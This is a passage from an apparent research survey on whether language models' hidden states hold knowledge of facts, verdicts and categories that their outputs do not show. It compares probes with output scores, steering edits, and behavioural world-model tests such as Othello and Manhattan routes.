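| Concealed | about 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
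| Absent | low | about as low | nothing in the linear readings |

Qwen3-0.6B's logic verdicts are mainly miscalibrated, and a small part is concealed. Calling a verdict absent means only that linear probes do not find it. They would also miss the category in the earlier example, which depends on whether two coordinates match, even though the hidden state completely determines it.

One result doesn't fit any of the three cases. When the prompt asked for the letter B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. Reversing the margin's sign would give an AUC of 0.97, so the margin did separate conclusions that followed from those that didn't. The model had linked the answers to the wrong letters, and changing the threshold can't correct that.

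All the AUCs on the logic task may partly reflect how implausible a false conclusion sounds by itself, which a probe could detect without using the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. That conclusion-only signal nearly disappeared for foils that kept the same words but swapped who did what to whom, where probes reached 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

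They then designed a task in which the candidate answer alone does not show whether it is right. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model must judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every wrong position is the correct final position of some other path with the same number of steps, so right and wrong candidates are equally common. A probe given only the candidate had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

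Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. This result serves as a control, because it shows that the method doesn't find a concealed verdict in every case. On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a gap of 0.118. The gap on the logic task was 0.076, so the hidden states had a larger advantage on these shorter paths, which had no surface cues and which the model could partly solve.

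### Why a threshold can't explain the gap in K

Villuri and colleagues cite *Inside-Out* but don't rerun its questions, and their main finding doesn't carry over to it. Because P(True) counts only the letters A and B, it is a function of the logit margin between them:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B)))

where z_A and z_B are the two raw scores. This function always rises with the margin, so it puts the answers in the same order. If the model leans towards A by the same amount for every proposed answer, each margin rises by a constant c, and

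(m_correct + c) − (m_wrong + c) = m_correct − m_wrong

The constant cancels, so K stays the same. This would hold even if the lean differed between questions, because K only compares answers to the same question. *Inside-Out* had in effect already compared its probe with the margin, and the probe did better for every model and relation.

A bias that varies from answer to answer wouldn't cancel out. For example, a model might give A a higher probability whenever the proposed answer is a famous name, which would push "BMW" above "Volvo" as the maker of the bus. The output would then rank the answers wrongly, and no single threshold could fix that. If the hidden states ranked them correctly and no output score did, that would count as hidden knowledge.

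The two studies' results still seem far apart, with a relative gap of 40% in one and an AUC gap of 0.008 in the other. This is partly because the first figure is a ratio and the second is a subtraction, but task difficulty probably matters more. The 8B model's margin already had an AUC of 0.980 on the logic task, so a probe could add at most 0.020. The models in *Inside-Out* answered only about a fifth of their questions correctly, which makes them more like Qwen3-0.6B on the short paths, where the probe added much more.

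The reversed letters raise a doubt about *Inside-Out*, because its P(True) score also relied on arbitrary letters. Those letters can't have been reversed throughout, since P(True) beat the other output scores everywhere, but they may still have weakened its performance. Repeating the test with "yes" and "no" would show whether the gap shrinks.

### Surface cues and labelled examples

Villuri and colleagues separately criticise studies in which a probe predicts whether a model's own written answer is correct. They had models write the conclusions themselves, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness. When they marked the answers by keywords, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 on new material and the probe 0.856. With more careful marking by two language models, the classifier beat the probe by 12 to 13 points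 for the 4B model. This was because the models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. Four measures of the question's difficulty also outperformed every probe applied just before the answer began.

Only part of this criticism applies to *Inside-Out*. The difficulty of a question can't help a probe rank the answers to it. The answers were short names, and the study did not mark them by keywords. But it reports no baseline built from the visible answers. Such a baseline would be useful because the added reference answers come from a database, while most of the wrong answers come from the model's own sampling, so a probe might favour names in a clean, standard form. Its training could have encouraged this, because the correct examples matched the database exactly and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common.

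A probe using form alone would rarely rank the right person first among 200 candidates, since many of the wrong ones are also properly written names. It could do better by ranking candidates from the right country and century higher. That would require some knowledge, but less than knowing whom the person married. A text-only classifier given both the question and the answer would help measure how much such cues improve the ranking.

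The probe also had the advantage of training on 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations, while the output scores had no training. The researchers removed overlapping facts, so the probe can't have memorised the test answers, and halving the number of training questions made little difference. But the probe could still learn which signals best predict a correct answer, so a fair comparison would also fit weights for the output scores on the same 2,000 questions.

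Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, add a check on whether the model ever saw the fact. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus, and wrote multiple-choice questions about material in that corpus and about events after the models' release. Facts about names that occur once in the corpus were 84% separable in the hidden states, but the models expressed only 54% of them in their answers. The difference narrowed in larger models. The two percentages measure different things, so their difference isn't comparable to the gap in K.

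For the 7B model, the linear-probe scores were 80 to 83% on material from the corpus and 61 to 64% on later events. This gap suggests that the probe uses more than the surface of an answer, since a probe that relied only on the surface might do about equally well on both. But surface cues could still explain the gap, because the questions on later events came from different sources, and Ye and colleagues kept only those that all three model sizes had repeatedly failed in an open-ended version.

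### How much of the output counts

Besides training, output scores differ in how many token scores they use. The margin between YES and NO uses only two, from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much information the other scores add. They gave pictures of simple objects to models that process both images and text, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether a picture contained a blue cylinder. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the picture from either the hidden states or the scores for the first word of the answer.

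For Qwen3-VL-8B, the accuracy in predicting the colour of the object in question was:

| Source | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 12% |
| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 14% |
| Scores for about a dozen variants of "yes" and "no" | 36% |
| Scores for 30 to 40 leading tokens | 84% |
| Best layer of hidden states | 85% |

A tester who looked only at the scores for "yes" and "no" would conclude that the model's output contained nothing about colour. With a few dozen more scores, the output was almost as informative as the hidden states. Scores for a modest number of tokens also contained information about properties that the question hadn't mentioned, though less reliably than about those it had. The hidden states had a larger advantage in predicting the number of other objects in the picture, with an average error of 0.60, compared with 1.78 for the two scores and 0.84 for several hundred.

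Companies often reveal only the scores of the top 20 tokens. When Fedzechkina and colleagues applied the same limit, accuracy on colour was at most 48%. So outsiders may be unable to recover some information from a closed model even though its full output contains it.

These results concern pictures, but they bear on the definition of hidden knowledge, which requires an internal score to beat every external one. *Inside-Out* establishes an advantage over three standard ways of scoring an output, none of which is a trained combination of many token scores. If such combinations count as external and the diversity condition holds, a linear probe on the last layer can't reveal any hidden knowledge. An answer could still be easier to read from an earlier layer.

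### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer, so a model can't fail simply because it fails to produce it. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained a linear probe to pick the correct option from the hidden state just before the answer, and compared its accuracy with that of the model's own choices. The table gives both models' accuracy in per cent and the number of points the probe added.

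| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe adds | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | 21.3 | 56.7 | 19.6 |
| BBQ, age | 83.2 | 9.3 | 59.9 | 29.3 |
| GSM8k | 47.8 | 2.5 | 32.6 | 4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9 | 2.6 | 58.6 | 3.4 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2 | 0.2 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 0.2 |
| PubMedQA | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | 0.0 |

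The paper describes the gap as widespread, but it was close to zero on most of the tests of factual knowledge. It was large on TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, and on BBQ, which tests social bias. The near-zero results may not conflict with *Inside-Out*, which found a gap for facts, because that study had models rank long lists of names as answers to questions about obscure people and products, while these tests offer three or four options.

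The large gaps could arise without any extra knowledge. About half of the BBQ questions don't give enough information, so the correct choice is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13 to 27% of cases and the probe in 38 to 51%. A probe trained on BBQ can improve its score just by learning that "undetermined" is often right. A bias for or against one option would be the multiple-choice equivalent of a badly placed threshold, and it would affect accuracy but not K. On TruthfulQA too, a probe could learn what kind of answer the benchmark rewards.

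Consistent with this, probes trained on one benchmark often failed to help on another, though Park, Pyun and Jo found some transfer between related benchmarks. They also shifted hidden states to make the model's choice match the probe's, which raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA to as much as 73.5%. Because the shift passes whatever the probe learned from its labels on to the model, the improvement isn't independent evidence that the model already knew the answers.

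### From facts and verdicts to categories

Nearly all of these experiments test facts about individual things, or verdicts such as whether a conclusion follows, not categories. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge of a fact without requiring knowledge of related facts, so a model can fully know that Paris is the capital of France without knowing that Paris is in France. Such connections are essential to an ontology. Hidden knowledge of facts therefore makes it more plausible that a model has categories its answers don't reveal, but it isn't evidence of any particular category.

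Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested categories of request, rather than kinds of thing, in *Structured but Silent*. They sorted requests to an AI assistant into eight classes using three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether the assistant must process that information, and whether the request changes anything in the world. "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information but no processing, and changes nothing. Linear probes on four models' hidden states got all three answers right for 92.5 to 94.8% of requests. When the models had to name the class themselves, with the definitions and four examples in the prompt, they were right for 54 to 69%.

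But a text classifier trained on the same 1,600 labelled requests as the probes, using only the words and letter sequences in each request, reached 86.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe beat the model's own answers by 26 points, and the text classifier beat them by 18. Most of the probe's advantage could therefore come from the labelled examples, which teach conventions that four examples can't. One such convention is that "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing in the world, even if the person obviously means to book one.

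The hidden states did have an advantage on requests worded to mislead. For example, one request asked how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" listed, but also stated the number, so it needed no outside information. The probes got all three answers right for 58 to 62% of these misleading requests, and the text classifiers for 36 to 39%. The hidden states thus contained information about the classes that these text classifiers missed. Choo and colleagues note that their results don't show that models use this information when they choose a tool.

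The findings on thresholds apply to behavioural tests of taxonomy. If a small model says YES to both "Is an owl a bird?" and "Is an owl a fish?", a tester who sees only the text might conclude that it doesn't distinguish birds from fish. The model's margin for YES over NO could still be reliably larger for the true statement. Testers with access to token scores should compare the two margins before deciding that a category is missing. Those who see only text can ask the model to choose between "bird" and "fish", so that a bias towards YES doesn't affect the answer.

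K could also measure hidden knowledge of categories. Suppose a model is asked which class of animal a dolphin belongs to, and the possible answers are "mammal", "fish", "bird", "reptile" and "amphibian". If the output ranks "fish" first and "mammal" second, K is 3/4. If a probe ranks "mammal" first, its K is 1. A difference like this over many animals, with the baselines above, would be evidence that animals can be classified more accurately from the hidden states than from the answers. Researchers would have to include animals that the model gets wrong, whereas Sakata and colleagues left such items out.

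Rare species would probably be the best test for knowledge that answers do not show. Training text often states that dolphins are mammals, so the output may already rank that answer first. In tests of facts, the larger gaps between hidden states and answers came from questions that models mostly got wrong. Even for rare species, a model that had memorised each animal's class separately could get a high K.

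## Whether the model uses the structure that is found

A model's hidden states can have a clear structure that does not help it with its task. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave small language models sentences about three people, such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", and had them complete "The first person that took a bus was". In both Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the hidden states for the dates formed a circle, with December next to January. The circle fit Qwen's hidden states better, with a score of 3.27 compared with 2.50 for Llama's. But Llama named the right person 81% of the time and Qwen only 36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

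A probe can't show whether the model uses the structure it finds. Researchers fit the probe separately from the model's later layers, so it may read directions that those layers don't use. To test for use, researchers can edit the hidden states and measure how the output changes. They can also test, without editing anything, whether the model's behaviour is as consistent as it would be if the model used the structure.

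### Moving a bird towards a fish

As in the earlier example, suppose the vector for "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "bird" is (2, 1, 0) and "fish" is (2, 0, 1). When a model processes a sentence about an owl, suppose the owl's hidden state is the bird vector. Adding (0, −1, 1) changes it to the fish vector and leaves the first number the same. If the later layers use these numbers in the way the taxonomy implies, the model should now describe something with fins instead of feathers but assign the same probability to its being an animal. Two other edits serve as comparisons.

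| Edit to the owl's hidden state | Feathers or fins? | Animal or plant? |
|---|---|---|
| From bird to fish | fins | animal |
| From bird to tree | neither | plant |
| Same distance in a random direction | feathers | animal |

Moving the state all the way to the fish point is a weak test of the hierarchy, because the model could store birds, fish and trees as unrelated categories, each with its own list of properties, and still output an animal. A better test would be to calculate the step from animal to plant using only fish and flowers, then apply it to the owl. If the model uses a single animal category for all its members, it should then output a plant for the owl too.

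Edits can mislead by moving a hidden state to a place the model never normally uses. If a model arranges the seven days of the week on a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Tuesday to Friday passes about 0.22 from the centre. The line's midpoint is at least 0.8 from every day, nearly the distance between neighbouring days (0.87), so the output there is weak evidence of how the model handles Wednesday.

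An edit can also change something the researchers didn't intend. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the curve's mean and spread. The researchers then took last-layer hidden states for lists with a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards those for a mean of 700. All these lists had a standard deviation of 100, but by the time the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions had become much more spread out. When the researchers instead followed the curved path through the states for intermediate means, the spread stayed much closer to 100. Both edits would have looked successful to someone who checked only the mean. In the owl example, an edit might produce fins and also make the model less sure that it is describing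 an animal, so researchers need to measure both.

The straight-line edit may have widened the spread without breaking anything, by producing uncertainty like that which follows an abrupt change in a list's mean. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's own predictions also widened, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

As with removal experiments, an edit may fail because the model has the same information elsewhere, for example in a mention of the owl's feathers. A large edit can also affect the output through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

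### Following the curve of the hidden states

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved edits. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took hidden states from layer 28 of 32. They averaged the states of all questions with the same answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

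To test the hidden-state curve, they replaced the model's state with each of 50 points on a path from one answer to another, such as Tuesday to Friday. When the path followed the curve, the most probable answer changed from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. When the path was a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any day.

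The researchers measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs. They also chose a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce it. The last two rows of the table give the fit (R²) between the hidden-state curve and each of two alternatives: the path of hidden states they found and a straight line.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
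| Correlation with output distances, measured along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, measured in a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from normal outputs, curved edit | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from normal outputs, straight edit | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Fit of the path found from outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
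| Fit of a straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On average, the straight edits departed from normal outputs 2.8 times as much as the curved ones. Part of this advantage follows from the design. The curve passes through the model's average state when it is about to answer "Wednesday", and the researchers put the days in calendar order. A curve drawn through seven unrelated clusters in the same order would also have produced the days in sequence. The design doesn't guarantee sensible outputs between the averages, so sensible outputs there are better evidence that the model uses the curve.

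The edits also came late in the model's computation, when it had probably worked out its answer. They show that the last few layers read the answer from these hidden states, but not that the model uses a circle to add four days to Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues leave editing the intermediate steps for future work.

Their closest result to the bird and fish prediction used an invented five-by-five grid of words, which the model learned from a random walk in the prompt. Moving the model's hidden state along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted vertical position and left the horizontal position almost unchanged, while straight-line edits again caused jumps. The model therefore processed vertical and horizontal position as separate properties, though a grid has no nested categories.

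They also report a correlation of 0.99 for the model that predicts pictures of a car in a valley, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The 0.99 correlation is less informative because they calculated this model's "output" probabilities of each position from the distances between hidden states, so the two quantities they compared were not independent. The smooth movement of the car in the predicted pictures is better evidence.

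### Adding noise to two dimensions

Tiblias and colleagues used a different edit in their study of dates. They first searched for a linear projection W of the hidden states in which the distances between dates matched those on a proposed shape. For a circle, the target distance between two dates is

d = 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the gap between them as a fraction of a year. Dates half a year apart have a distance of 2, and 31 December is almost on top of 1 January. The researchers repeated the search for lines, clusters and other shapes, then compared the errors on dates they hadn't used in the fitting. The best shape depended on the question. When the prompt ended by asking who was born in a particular season, the same kinds of dates formed clusters.

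They then added random noise to Llama-3.2-3B's first layer, at the last token of each date. Noise in two of the 3,072 dimensions, chosen by the projection, lowered accuracy, and more noise lowered it further. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. At low noise levels, noise in all the dimensions lowered accuracy far more than noise in the two chosen ones.

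The random subspaces are the right kind of baseline, and they make it hard to dismiss the result as general damage. But adding noise tests only whether the model needs the information in those two dimensions, not whether it uses their circular arrangement. If the dates had been scattered over the same two dimensions in no particular order, noise would have blurred them just as badly. To test whether the model uses the circle, researchers would have to move a date's representation from December to January and check that the answer changed as it would for a date a few weeks later.

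Edits to later layers had less effect. Tiblias and colleagues suspect that by then the information has spread to other tokens, from which the model can rebuild the date. Even after the first-layer edits, later layers formed a rough version of the original shape.

They also found that models with better-fitting shapes tended to answer more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.51. This held only for the three Llama models that did better than guessing. Qwen had a good circle but answered poorly, so it was not one of them.

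### How context moves a concept

A word's context also changes its hidden state, without any editing. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured these changes in 23 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others, such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of". A word's displacement is its hidden state in one of the other prompts minus its hidden state in the neutral prompt.

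On average, context moves words substantially in one direction. In four models examined closely, a word's displacement was typically 38 to 50 degrees from this average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. The paper emphasises that words move in different directions and that no single direction accounts for more than 15% of the variation, but this variation is measured around the average movement. Editing every word with one shared vector is therefore a reasonable approximation of what context does, though it misses part of the change. The missing part is related to the word's meaning. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words strayed less from the average direction (−0.21 to −0.41).

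Different models also moved words in related ways. To predict how "owl" would move in Llama, Hu and colleagues looked up which words moved like "owl" in Qwen. If the similarity was 0.8 for "robin" and 0.2 for "chair", the prediction was 0.8 times the displacement of "robin" in Llama plus 0.2 times that of "chair". In all three target models, these predictions for held-out words beat predictions with shuffled weights and random vectors, which both scored around zero. A model's agreement with the largest Qwen model correlated more reliably with its score on a general knowledge test (0.78) than with its size (0.31, not statistically significant).

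Shuffled weights are an easy baseline to beat, and weights taken from fixed word vectors would be harder. More importantly, Hu and colleagues changed the prompts but never edited a hidden state. Their results therefore describe regular changes that accompany a change of context, but don't show that later layers use those changes.

### Different routes to the same state

Behavioural tests can check whether a model uses a structure without any access to its hidden states. Much of this work began with *Emergent World Representations* (2023), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of Othello moves without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could read the board from the hidden states, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match. The models also nearly always predicted legal moves.

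Legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

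Their own tests use the fact that two sequences of moves leading to the same position must allow the same continuations. The model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same position and samples 30 continuations that the model allows after the first. The model passes only if it also allows all 30 after the second. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the model allows different continuations where it should.

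Three transformers were trained on directions for journeys through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and the third from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
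| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A model can easily have a good probe score and a poor compression score. Suppose two routes to the same corner produce the hidden states (5, 1) and (5, −1), where the first number encodes the corner and the second depends on the route. A probe can recover corner 5 from both states, so it scores well. But if the later layers also use the second number, the model may allow a left turn after one route and rule it out after the other. This lowers the compression score, because compression requires the model to allow the same turns after every route to the same corner.

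The compression test is also strict, because one mismatch in 30 continuations counts as a failure. If each continuation independently had a 2.3% chance of revealing a mismatch, the expected score would be about 0.50, and a 7.4% chance would lower it to about 0.10. A model can therefore score low even if it treats most continuations consistently.

A test with detours gives a better idea of the practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one and counted how many journeys still reached their destination by a valid route. The shortest-route model's success rate fell from 99% to 69% with 1% of turns replaced, and to 8% with 10% replaced. The random-walk model failed half the compression tests, but it still completed every journey with 10% of turns replaced and 74% of journeys with 75% replaced.

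They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's directions and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors alone do not explain the model's map.

Othello gives the clearest contrast between probes and behaviour. Li's team had trained one model on championship games and another on synthetic ones, and the two scored about equally on the usual tests, including probes. On compression, which measures whether a model treats different routes to the same board alike, the synthetic model scored 0.98 and the championship model 0.00. A good predictor might treat those routes differently because the order of moves in a real game reveals how skilled the players are. But that can't explain why the championship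 model made illegal moves. When 10% of moves were replaced by random legal ones, it completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the synthetic model.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 for compression. Here, compression measured whether a model judged further statements the same way after different clues that left the same seating plans possible. The other models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.08 and 0.53. A similar test for categories could give a model either "a dax is an owl" or "a dax is a bird, and more precisely an owl", then check whether it accepts the same further claims about the dax in both cases.

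### What a model learns from a few examples

A structure that a model uses should also affect how it generalises. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this. The researchers gave each possible state a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few labelled sequences, and examined its predictions for new ones. If the model generalises by state, two Othello games that end with the same board should get the same prediction, and games that end with different boards should often get different ones. They repeated the test with many random labellings, and also used a simpler task in which a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions.

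The table gives both scores for two kinds of network, before and after they learned to predict the next move. A perfect score is 1.

| | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
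| Mamba, trained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Training a transformer to predict Othello moves did not make it better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. The trained models seemed to group boards by which moves were legal, which is enough to predict the next legal move. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model further to output the whole board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. They also cite 2024 work by jylin04 and colleagues, who found that an Othello model's internal computation resembled a collection of rules of thumb.

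Their physics experiment had a more extreme result. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences, and it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict gravitational forces, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend only on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

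These tests measure what a model learns easily, which is not quite the same as what its hidden states contain. During further training, a model can learn a shortcut that bypasses information it already has. The scores still have some practical meaning, because models with better scores also learned related tasks more easily, such as judging which player had more pieces on the board.

The equivalent test for a taxonomy would be to train a model further on statements that a few species have an invented enzyme and a few others don't, then ask whether other species have it, including animals that look like plants, such as corals.

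### When a hidden state represents a category

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a hidden state to represent a property in "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" (2023). "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024) summarises them as information, use and misrepresentation. The hidden state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property.

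Probes test the first condition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to an old philosophical idea that smoke carries information about fire, and gives the probing of an Othello model as an example. But nothing in the smoke uses that information, and smoke without a fire isn't a mistake. The other two conditions are meant to exclude such cases.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, so a state might represent "bird" when the model answers questions but not when it writes a story. This makes claims about representation less general and, the paper argues, less useful for explanation. The paper also rejects Harding's third condition, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers it redundant for its own purposes. The condition is still worth keeping for claims about categories because it suggests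 a practical test. When the hidden state puts an animal in the wrong category, the model's answers should contain the same mistake.

Category hierarchies meet the first condition, because Park and colleagues' concept vectors and Sakata and colleagues' linear maps both worked on items that were not used to fit them.

There is much less evidence that the model uses the structure. Park and colleagues added their concept vectors only at the final hidden state, after all the layers had run, so their experiment can't show whether the layers use them. Sakata and colleagues' maps provide some indirect evidence because they come from the model's own computation. But the maps describe the model's average response to small changes, which doesn't establish what would happen if someone moved its internal state for an owl all the way to the states for fish. Experiments that edited representations of weekdays,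 dates and grids show that models can use geometric structure, but none of them involved a taxonomy or tested whether the model uses one animal category for both birds and fish, which would make the structure a hierarchy.

Misrepresentation remains untested for taxonomies. The linear map placed "dolphin" under fish, but the study left out items that Llama got wrong, so the model must have answered correctly about dolphins. The error is probably in the map, or in a part of the hidden state that the answer didn't depend on. A better test would start with animals that the model gets wrong. If the hidden state contained the same error, and moving the state to the correct category corrected the model's answers about that animal, the category would meet all three conditions.
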